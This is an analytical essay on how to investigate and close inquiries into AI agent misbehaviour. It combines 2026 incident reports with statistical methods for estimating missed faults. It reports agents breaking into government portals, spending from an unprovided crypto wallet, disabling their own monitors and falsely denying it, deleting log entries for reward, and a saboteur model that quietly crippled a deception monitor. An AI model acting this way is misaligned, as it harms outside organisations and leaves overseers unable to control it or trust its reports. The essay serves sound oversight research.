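*Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) provides some more direct evidence about when agents stop. Agents searched for safety bugs in code written in Rust, a programming language, and could read the projects' public lists of known problems. Three audits by a freely downloadable model repeated problems from those lists, added at most two new ones and ended within 19 minutes, after spending no more than $0.40 of a $10 budget. The agent may have stopped because the known problems gave it enough to report.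 However, all 24 audits read the lists, including the most successful ones, so known problems don't always end the search.

That model found more new bugs when it was given a target number of findings. Its three audits with a target found 30, 30 and 22, compared with 18, 0 and 14 in the three without any guidance. A commercial model did no better with the full set of guidance, finding 12, 18 and 16 new bugs with it and 15, 19 and 28 without. When the researchers asked it for at least 60 findings, it filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes. A target can therefore keep some agents searching, but three audits per condition are too few to tell which ones.

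A first find can also help an investigator find the rest. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) observe in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* that developers usually close a bug report once they have fixed the bug, although similar code elsewhere in the program often contains the same mistake. Their system, BugStone, uses the known bug as a pattern and has a language model check the rest of the program for other instances. In the payment program, an investigator could similarly use the altered test as a pattern and check every other test the agent had touched. That would find more altered tests, but not the doctored history, which is a different kind of fault.

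## Did first accounts of real AI incidents turn out to be incomplete?

Investigators of a real incident have no list of planted faults to check their findings against, so the main way to tell what a first account left out is to compare it with later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both extended their accounts of agents' misbehaviour during 2026.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped its control and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside firms published technical reports on the attack. But Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed some matters. The attack led OpenAI to review earlier training and evaluation runs, and it set up a web page for the cases it disclosed. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases, most from May or June.

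OpenAI published six cases on 16 September, the first under a new disclosure framework. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that unreleased models hid errors, misused credentials and moved files online.

OpenAI disclosed four more cases in mid-October. All four happened in June, but OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

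Both models had written down doubts about what they were doing, so the evidence existed from the start. In the hospital case, a second AI model marked some of the agent's answers right and others wrong, but didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has argued that when a grader misses cheating during training, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur.

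Some cases took two or three months to surface, so others from August and September may not have surfaced by mid-October. The cluster of cases in May and June therefore doesn't show that agents behaved worst then.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The best-documented case is a breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into the Medicare portal.

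Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. A few come from press reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing "billions" of past runs |
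| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and notify the country's cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has now heard |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
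| 24 September | The breach becomes public |
| 28–29 September | OpenAI apologises and names four agencies |
| 6 October | OpenAI concedes to Australian lawmakers that it handled the incident badly |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to notice it and at least another 29 to email Services Australia. The Australian authorities then took 14 days to read the email, check it and prepare the announcement.

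OpenAI wrote in the email that the model had made the server carry out instructions without having an account, read parts of internal files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or deleted data, but it could have missed such actions if its logs didn't capture all of the model's activity.

The larger change was in the number of agencies. The email concerned one agency's portal, while OpenAI's apology nearly three weeks later covered four, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. OpenAI may already have known about the other three when it wrote the email, since a warning to one agency would naturally describe only that agency's systems. To settle the question, we would need the dates on which OpenAI discovered each case.

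OpenAI attributes part of the delay to wanting to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a full account is almost the opposite of closing an inquiry too early, but it had a downside. Services Australia was still validating the weakness and strengthening its security on 14 September, a month after OpenAI had recorded the breach.

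### Switching off the monitor and denying it

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents weakened the systems that watch for misbehaviour. The details below come from ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

| | First case (3 October) | Second case (found 6 October) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Making a repair | Migrating a program |
| Act | Disabled automatic alerts | Removed the program's connection to a monitor |
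| Agent's reason | An earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's chat history | Matching a reference version of the program |
| Effect on monitoring | The security team lost its automatic alerts | The program lost its monitoring |
| False statement | None reported | Told the user it hadn't removed the monitor |

Both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggests this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks, but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

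Over-persistence explains the two acts better than it explains the denial. An agent might remove a monitor because the reference program doesn't have one, but that doesn't explain why it would then tell the user the monitor was still there. The agent had thought about the monitor during the task, which makes an innocent mistake less likely, though a careless summary could still produce a false denial.

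As in the payment program example, correcting only the false statement in the second case would leave the real damage in place. Even after someone restored the monitor, investigators would need to find out what had happened while it was missing, without records from the monitor. Unlike most misconduct, removing monitoring therefore makes other components harder to find.

OpenAI disclosed these cases within about two and a half weeks, compared with months for the June ones. It has extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation traffic, which may have helped it find problems sooner. But any October case disclosed by 20 October must have been found quickly, so these two cases don't show that OpenAI now finds most incidents that fast.

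### The incident outside Anthropic's first search

The clearest example of an incomplete first account comes from Anthropic. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet.

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed that its search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic says it missed the set because it had used an AI agent to search, which it did because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

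By Anthropic's account, the scan missed the fourth incident because it left out the transcripts that contained it, not because anyone misjudged the incident or felt that three were enough. It is uncomfortable, though, that Anthropic found the gap while preparing material for an outsider rather than through a planned check of its own search.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

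That makes another incident of the same kind much less likely, but the first scan discarded 98% of the transcripts, and an incident that left none of the expected signs would have been among them. Finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test, because a process that catches half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16. The same partner also built the tests that produced all four, so the incidents may have been unusually alike.

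Anthropic's account of the cause changed too. In all four incidents, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the campaigner Nathan Calvin about a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress and later walked back. The letter described such incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. The mistake gave Claude access to real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what Claude did there.

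In a separate case, testers at the UK AI Security Institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so a configuration mistake can't explain what happened. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. On 23 October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined one of the nine transcripts in depth and also covered the other eight, and the institute published a further report.

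### Why the accounts grew

A late disclosure could mean that investigators stopped too soon after their first finding. It could also mean that they searched somewhere new, that lawyers delayed publication, or that the company released its results in stages.

The evidence best supports new searches as the explanation for later discoveries. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and Anthropic found its fourth incident by scanning transcripts it had missed. OpenAI's late discovery of three of the four June cases fits this pattern. There is no sign of an earlier inquiry into the Medicare breach that could have stopped too soon. OpenAI widened its search after the Hugging Face attack.

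The UK case is an example of staged publication. Anthropic had said in September that it planned to assess those transcripts later, and it did.

OpenAI chose not to disclose another case, and confirmed it in early September only after Reuters had reported it. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, with activity dating back to mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had withheld the case because it was similar to others it had already shared. That might be a reasonable policy for describing kinds of misbehaviour, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how widespread the misbehaviour is.

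There is little direct evidence that lawyers delayed disclosure. In the wiki case, Fortune (2026) reported unnamed employees' claims that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and didn't disclose when it first knew. Lawyers may have slowed other disclosures, but OpenAI said it delayed the Medicare disclosure because it wanted a complete account.

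None of these cases clearly shows an inquiry that stopped because its first finding seemed to explain everything. Anthropic's July search comes closest because it ended with relevant transcripts unread, but Anthropic apparently didn't know they were relevant. Anthropic published quickly and had to add an incident, while OpenAI waited for a fuller account of the Medicare breach and left the agency uninformed.

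Most of these later accounts added whole incidents or affected organisations rather than further components of a known act, so they are better evidence that companies miss incidents than that they miss parts of them. Public accounts also contain too little detail to calculate component recall. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, warns that many contain very little information, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident data leave out evidence such as a model's chain of thought and browser history. A company's first account could be missing components that no later account has added.

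### What METR could see

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to July, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. That gap concerned chemical and biological risks rather than misbehaving agents.

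On 20 October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes, or might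 misbehave only in circumstances that are hard to find.

How reassuring a clean result is depends on how often the methods would catch a real problem, as with the unflagged search in the leaked-answer case. METR didn't estimate how often they would.

The review was also fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, without the broader access Anthropic has since given METR. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

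In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar position on a different section, about the risk from AI automating research. It agreed that this risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied partly on evidence that emerged after the model's release. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

Giving investigators more access doesn't always let the public check more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerned the pace of research rather than misbehaviour. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, but readers couldn't examine that evidence.

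## How can investigators estimate what they have not found?

Investigators can estimate how many problems they have missed if they know something about how well they searched. The simplest calculation applies when a search finds nothing.

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed that an agent's closing report is false, and estimates a 40% chance that the agent also altered a test. The reviewer then searches for altered tests with a method that would find one 60% of the time if it were there. Out of 100 runs like this, 40 contain an altered test, and the search finds 24 of those and misses 16. It also finds nothing in the 60 runs without an altered test. Of the 76 runs where the search finds nothing, 16 contain an altered test, so finding nothing lowers the chance from 40% to 21%.

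In general, let q be the chance that another component exists and b the chance that every search so far would have missed it. After finding nothing, the chance that it exists is

q × b / (1 − q + q × b)

A second search that also finds nothing can lower the chance further, but only if it would catch some of what the first one missed. In the table, each search alone misses 40% of altered tests.

| Second search | Chance that both searches miss an altered test | Chance that one remains |
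|---|---|---|
| Misses are unrelated to the first search's | 16% | 10% |
| Some blind spots are the same | 28% | 16% |
| All blind spots are the same | 40% | 21% |

The reviewer also has to know what share of altered tests the search would find. If that share is only 30%, the chance that an altered test is present is still 32% after one empty search.

### Misses that repeat

Vision researchers measure how often misses repeat by showing people the same display twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, call the share of targets missed the first time P1, the share missed the second time P2 and the share missed both times P12. If misses are random, P12 should equal P1 × P2. If people always miss the same targets, it should equal the smaller of P1 and P2. When the result is in between, the share of targets that a person would never find is

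(P12 − P1 × P2) / (1 − P1 − P2 + P12)

In the middle row of the table, this is 0.12 / 0.48, or 25%. That search would miss a quarter of the altered tests no matter how often investigators repeated it, so even after 100 empty searches there would be a 14% chance that one remained.

People are more likely to miss the same target repeatedly when it is hard to see. When Li, Hulleman and Wolfe's participants looked for a clear T among Ls, their misses were almost entirely random. On a noisy background, some misses were random and others repeated. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* (2026), Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe had 22 people search displays twice, many of which contained two Ts. When both Ts were clear, people missed a T both times in 4.8% of displays, about the rate expected by chance. When one was faint, they did so in 17.8%, mostly because they missed the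 same T twice.

In *I'll ask you again* (Ernst and Wolfe, 2026), people looked for pictures of objects. Whenever they missed one, the next display contained the same object in a new place among new distractors. When looking for a category, people normally found 85% of objects, but they found only 62% of those they had just missed. When looking for a specific picture, the rates were 94% and 80%. The missed objects may have been hard to recognise, or people may have briefly forgotten what they were looking for. If they had forgotten, waiting before searching again or asking someone else to search might help more than these figures suggest.

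Searching in a different way can find some of the targets that people keep missing. When Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025) put a yellow box around every letter in a display, people missed fewer of the faintest Ts, mainly because they looked at places they would otherwise have skipped. Li and co-workers had earlier tried random yellow dots and a window that moved across the display, but neither helped.

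These are simple laboratory tasks, so applying their results to reviewers of AI agents is an inference. But AI reviewers do share blind spots. For example, the coding agents missed many of the same security flaws.

### Comparing two teams

When investigators have found several problems, they can estimate how many remain using *capture-recapture*. Biologists developed this method to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then seeing how many marked ones they catch again. For an investigation, two teams search the same work separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's problems. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 10 problems are half of the total, so there are 20. The teams have found 16 between them, which leaves four.

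If two teams find n₁ and n₂ problems, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ / m. For example, if they find 10 and 12 problems, with six in common, the estimate is 20. Small changes in the overlap affect it considerably: with five in common it would be 24, and with seven about 17. Chapman's variant for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1, gives 19.4 for the original example. Neither formula is much use for a single act with three components, but they could help to estimate how many tests an agent altered across a large project.

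The estimate is too low if problems that one team finds are also easier for the other team to find. This can happen even if the teams never speak to each other. Suppose a project contains 10 obvious problems, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 20 obscure ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 11 problems, about 8 of them in common. Together they have found about 14 different problems, and the formula gives a total of about 15. They would therefore expect to have missed about one problem, when they have missed about 16.

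Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two teams that specialise in different kinds of problem will find few of the same ones, however thorough they are. False alarms also raise the estimate. If two of the second team's 10 finds are wrong and the first team didn't make the same mistakes, the correct estimate is 12 × 8 / 6, or 16, instead of 20. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) points out that when one list is complete and correct, false finds in the other multiply the estimate by one divided by the share of its finds that are real. This matters for AI audits because Shenoy and colleagues' auditors made about three wrong or unmatched guesses for every correct one.

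Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to decide whether to inspect a document again. In the first studies nobody knew the true number of defects, so the researchers could only ask inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the estimates on documents with 15 to 29 known defects. NASA software professionals had inspected the documents, and the study combined their results to simulate teams of different sizes.

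The estimates tended to be too low, and none of the methods was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version that accounts for some defects being harder to find than others. The estimates may have been even further below the true number, because the known defects in the NASA documents were those that developers had found later, and the developers could have missed some.

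A rough estimate can still help with a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to reinspect software. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) found in simulations that using Chapman's formula to decide was better than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a weak baseline, though, because software inspections found only 57% of defects on average in a review the paper cites.

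### Counting actions that no log recorded

In 2026, researchers began applying capture-recapture to AI agents. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from every record. Theodoro replayed agents' sessions on a test system and temporarily shut down the software that forwards logs, so the logs were missing some records. Each run had 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% of them appeared in no record.

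Theodoro compared a list of every action in either of two logs with a list drawn from the *end state*, meaning the data and outgoing messages that existed when the run finished. The second list missed about 40% of actions because later actions had undone or overwritten them, but it didn't depend on the logging software.

The method's 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, and its best estimate was typically off by about four actions. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, most apparently because the laptop running the tests went to sleep or was low on battery. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

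When Theodoro compared the two logs and ignored the end state, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in only 10 of the 277 runs. The estimates were 54 actions too low on average because the same shutdowns had removed records from both logs, so two similar logs can agree closely even when both are missing the same records.

The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose records 20% more often for actions that left no trace in the end state. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before. Investigators therefore have to check the estimate's assumptions by examining how the system produces and stores its records, because the estimate itself doesn't show whether they hold.

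Theodoro cites two other uses from 2026. Hirashima estimated how complete a language-model audit of a web application was by treating different ways of auditing it as separate searches. Kansal used language models to look for mislabelled data, but the resulting ranges were too wide to be more useful than a count of the errors found.

### Planting faults

Investigators can also estimate how many faults a search misses by planting some in the work. If a team finds 15 of 20 planted faults, its recall is about 75%. If it also finds 12 real faults, the estimated total of real faults is 12 / 0.75, or 16, so about four remain. Mills proposed this method for software testing in 1972.

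With only 20 planted faults, the recall estimate is uncertain. Finding 15 of 20 is consistent with a true recall between about 51% and 91%, which would put the total anywhere from 13 to 24.

A larger problem is that real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the team finds 75% of the planted faults but only 40% of the real ones, and has found 12 real faults, there are about 30 in total. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 objection by Musa and others that planted faults are much easier to find because it is hard to make them resemble real ones. Some planted faults may instead be harder to find. The saboteur in Shenoy and colleagues' study deliberately hid the faults, so the auditors' low recall may not apply to ordinary mistakes.

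Researchers should also plant about as many flaws as they expect to find, because recall can fall as the number of flaws rises. Pushkar and colleagues' best model found 94% of flaws when each C file had one, but only 46% when each had nine. If investigators found 12 real flaws, the first rate would imply a total of about 13, and the second about 26.

### When a sample is clean

A sample with no problems doesn't show that the rest of the work has none. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* explains that a common way of calculating a margin of error gives zero when auditors find no errors, as if they had checked everything. Auditors instead need an upper limit on how much error could remain.

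Under the *rule of three*, a reviewer who checks n runs at random and finds no problem can be 95% confident that no more than about 3/n of all runs have one. If the true share is p, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n, and setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n. For example, if a reviewer checks 300 of an agent's 10,000 runs and finds no altered tests, the limit is 1%, so the agent could still have altered tests in about 100 runs.

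This assumes that the reviewer would recognise every problem. If the reviewer would recognise only a share d of them, the limit becomes 3 / (n × d). With d at 50%, 300 clean runs give a limit of 2%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar reasoning to tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. The public benchmark AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a clean result, with no harmful output, puts the upper limit on the model's harm rate just under 0.6%. This is useful for common harms but not for rare ones. Suppose a developer thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 44%.

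Adding prompts to a test doesn't always make it more likely to catch a harmful model. Kaur argues that if a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, all its answers follow from that one decision. If a harmful model has a 20% chance of recognising a test and behaving well throughout, it has at least a 20% chance of a clean result, whether the test has 500 prompts or 500,000.

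### Kinds of failure nobody has seen yet

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next run will fail in a new way by dividing the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 30 types each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the estimated chance is about 3%.

There could still be many unseen types if each is rare. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to machine learning, describes Chao's method for estimating a lower bound on the number of unseen types. The simplest version squares the number of types seen once, then divides by double the number seen twice. If 15 types appeared twice in the example above, this gives 900 / 30, so there are probably at least 30 types still to find.

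The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the estimate looks low enough may stop when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it.

A test of the method used about 5,000 coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to show that the chance of a new type was below 10%. That number is high for such a modest assurance, partly because the types were so narrow that most appeared only once or twice. Using a cheaper, less reliable labeller cut the number of careful labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The method also requires that every real failure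 has some chance of a careful check, because the cheap labeller could otherwise miss the same kind of failure every time.

### When an agent hides what it did

Deliberate concealment makes all of these estimates less reliable. Reviewers who tested their search on obvious edits will overestimate its chance of finding disguised ones, so they will be too reassured when they find nothing. Two teams will both tend to miss what the agent hid. Real faults will be harder to find than planted ones, unless the planted ones are equally well hidden. If reviewers would recognise only 10% of disguised edits, the upper limit on how often such edits occur, after 300 clean runs, rises from 1% to 10%.

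An agent might also behave differently in the runs that people check. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite set of clean tests can rule out an attacker who does nothing until the system is approved. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees about agents' multi-step tasks rest on assumptions that audits don't test.

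Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Theodoro cites research by Qin and colleagues (2026) in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and sometimes without being asked when doing so raised their reward. Nobody tampered with the logs in Theodoro's main test, so its good results may not hold for an agent that does.

Concealment usually makes these estimates too low, so investigators who suspect it should generally treat an estimated total as a minimum. In that case, a rule-of-three limit covers only problems the reviewer could have recognised, in runs like those sampled. False alarms can still make a two-team estimate too high, so investigators need to confirm each reported problem before counting it.

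In the payment program, two reviewers who read only the closing report and the doctored history might each find the false report and nothing else. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of one problem (1 × 1 / 1), with none left to find. Comparing the test with a backup that the agent couldn't edit would be more useful than a third reading of the same records.

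## How should an AI misbehaviour investigation be run and closed?

Doctors who treat accident victims expect to miss injuries at first. They treat whatever threatens the patient's life, then quickly examine the rest of the body. A patient who is unconscious, or in agony from a broken leg, may not mention a sore wrist. Many hospitals therefore repeat the whole examination within about a day and review every scan and blood test. They do this *trauma tertiary survey* even if the first team thinks it has found everything.

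The tertiary survey finds missed injuries, but the number depends heavily on how hard doctors look. *The effect of tertiary surveys on missed injuries in trauma* (Keijzers, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2012) combined nine studies, in which the survey found a missed injury in 4.3% of patients. The rates in individual studies ranged from 1.3% to 65%. In the study with the highest rate, one doctor who knew the purpose of the research carried out every survey, and only 30 of the 134 patients with a missed injury had a clinically significant one.

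A better measure is how many injuries staff still discover late, after the survey should have caught them. Keijzers and colleagues found one study that used this measure. After a hospital introduced the survey, the rate fell from 2.4% of 3,412 patients to 1.5% of 3,442 (p = 0.01), or about nine fewer patients per 1,000. More of the later patients were in intensive care, where late discoveries are more common, so a change in the patients probably doesn't explain the fall. But the study wasn't randomised, and other care at the hospital may have improved too.

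An Australian hospital saw no clear benefit when it introduced a standard survey form and trained staff to use it. Keijzers, Campbell and colleagues (2013), in *A Prospective Evaluation of Missed Injuries in Trauma Patients*, telephoned patients a month after they went home. The hospital had missed an injury in 13.7% of patients before the change and 11.5% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. But staff surveyed only 42% of patients after the change, up from 27%. Even a perfect survey would have lowered the rate only to about 11%, and the study had too few patients to detect a drop that small.

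*What is the effect of a formalised trauma tertiary survey procedure* describes a plan for a randomised trial, but the trial's results don't seem to have been published. For now, the case for repeating the examination rests on common sense and fairly weak evidence.

### Finding every intruder before removing one

Computer security teams also keep searching after a first find, because an intruder they remove from one machine may have a way back in through another. The current US guidance, from the standards institute NIST, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). It tells responders to check other possible targets, as well as the known ones, for signs of intrusion, and to identify every affected machine so that they can repair them all. If they skip this search or do it superficially, an attack could continue indefinitely on machines nobody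 is watching.

Something like this happened at the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees. It learned of an intruder in March 2014. According to CBS News' *Report slams government agency for missed opportunities before hack*, officials watched the intruder for two months, then removed him over a weekend in late May. A few weeks before that removal, a second intruder had entered using a contractor's login. Nobody noticed the second intruder until April 2015, and by then he or she had stolen background checks and fingerprints. The breach affected more than 21 million people.

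CBS News suggests that officials missed the second intruder because they were concentrating on the first. But the congressional report quoted by Krebs on Security (2016) blames "gaps in OPM's security posture". When the agency later used a better scanning tool, it found malware throughout its computers, so searching for longer with the old tools might have achieved little.

Responders can also repair the right machine but leave the intruder's malware on it. In April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency described malware called FIRESTARTER on Cisco firewalls (CISA, 2026). Attackers had installed it through software flaws, and it could survive the updates that fixed those flaws. SecurityWeek reports that at least one federal agency was infected before 25 September 2025 and remained infected after the repairs.

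Repairs to hijacked websites often fail too. *Remedying Web Hijacking* examined more than 760,000 cases in which Google had detected a hijacking. About 80% of owners had removed the visible damage when they first asked Google to clear their site, but attackers hijacked over 12% of sites again within 30 days. The study attributes this to owners not fixing the underlying weakness, though some of the new attacks may have used a different weakness.

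### Acting before the inquiry is finished

Harm may continue while investigators keep searching. Some attackers break into a network and then hand over access to another group, which might install ransomware. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Any damage comes after the handover, but investigators still have little time to study the network carefully. NIST warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous. The second intruder at the personnel agency apparently got in while officials were watching the first.

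AI investigators can usually stop the harm first and investigate fully later, as trauma teams stop the bleeding before they do a full examination. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020) warns that intruders who realise they have been noticed may hide or do more damage, which gives security teams a reason to wait before acting. That reason often won't apply to AI, because a company can pause an AI agent in the middle of a task, and a paused agent can't react. This is an inference, and it would be wrong if other copies of the agent were still running and could learn of the pause.

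One flag is often enough to justify a pause. Suppose one in ten of a monitor's flags is right, a pause costs $1,000, and the misbehaviour would otherwise cause $50,000 of damage. Pausing avoids a loss of $5,000 on average, so it is worth doing even though the flag is probably wrong. But the same flag would be a very poor reason to announce what the agent did or to declare the rest of its work sound.

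In the payment program example, the company should hold outgoing payments for manual approval as soon as a reviewer finds that the agent's report is false, even if it doesn't yet know about the altered test. The mistake in the original story was closing the case after correcting the report.

### Eight steps and the evidence for them

The procedure below combines the practices and findings described so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole on AI misbehaviour, and some parts have better support than others.

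| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the record | Borrowed from security practice |
| 2. List the components the act would need | Inferred, partly from a study of auditors |
| 3. Treat the flag as a starting point | Borrowed from trauma care, auditing and security |
| 4. Search for each component with a suitable tool | Inferred, though a trial with coding agents supports dividing up the search |
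| 5. Give a second team the material without the first finding | Supported by trials of letter searches, and borrowed from trauma care |
| 6. Check that every flag reaches the summary | Supported by one small trial on AI models |
| 7. Estimate what remains and decide whether to continue | Estimation methods supported by trials on software; stopping rule inferred |
| 8. Publish a closing statement | Borrowed from security practice |

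The company copies the payment program, its tests, its change history and the agent's command log before anyone repairs anything. If the reviewer deletes "fully verified" from the only copy of the report, later investigators lose the evidence that the agent made the claim. CISA lists repairing a system before saving its data as a common mistake when responding to an attack.

Investigators need more than a copy of the agent's messages to find out why it acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on investigating AI models, recommends keeping at least the full message history and snapshots of the file system, so that investigators can repeat the run. They may still fail to reproduce it if the agent used a live website that has since changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adds system documentation and information about the agent's tools to the list of what to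 keep. The company should also keep the exact version of the model, because a newer version might behave differently and have different activations.

CISA recommends keeping logs for at least a year. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have discovered June's unauthorised cryptocurrency payment.

Before searching further, the investigators list what an agent would have needed to do to make the false report useful. Audit seniors who identified more risks specific to a fraud wrote better plans for finding it. This suggests that such a list might help, but nobody has tested one with AI investigators.

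| Component | Question about the payment program | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could the agent edit tests and the change history? | Permission settings and command log |
| Act | Why did the failing test start to pass? | A backup of the tests that the agent couldn't edit |
| Concealment | Did the agent disguise what it had changed? | Older copies of the history on colleagues' computers |
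| Report | Which of the agent's claims are false or incomplete? | A fresh run of the original tests |
| Cause | Why did the agent do it? | Repeated runs with different instructions |

A list like this can help reviewers catch a report that is technically true but misleading. One of the saboteurs trained by Treutlein and colleagues had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It stopped the monitor from loading the patterns used to recognise deception, then reported that it had simplified the program and that the service should restart. The service probably would have restarted, so a reviewer who checked only that claim could have approved a monitor that detected nothing.

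**Investigators should treat the flag as a starting point.** Having found that the words "fully verified" were false, they should ask what the agent hadn't verified. They should also examine parts of the run that have no obvious connection to the flag, as a trauma team examines the left arm of a patient with a broken right leg. Otherwise they will find only misconduct that fits their first theory. The wider search may also turn up harmless oddities, so they should record each oddity as a question to answer rather than as further proof of guilt.

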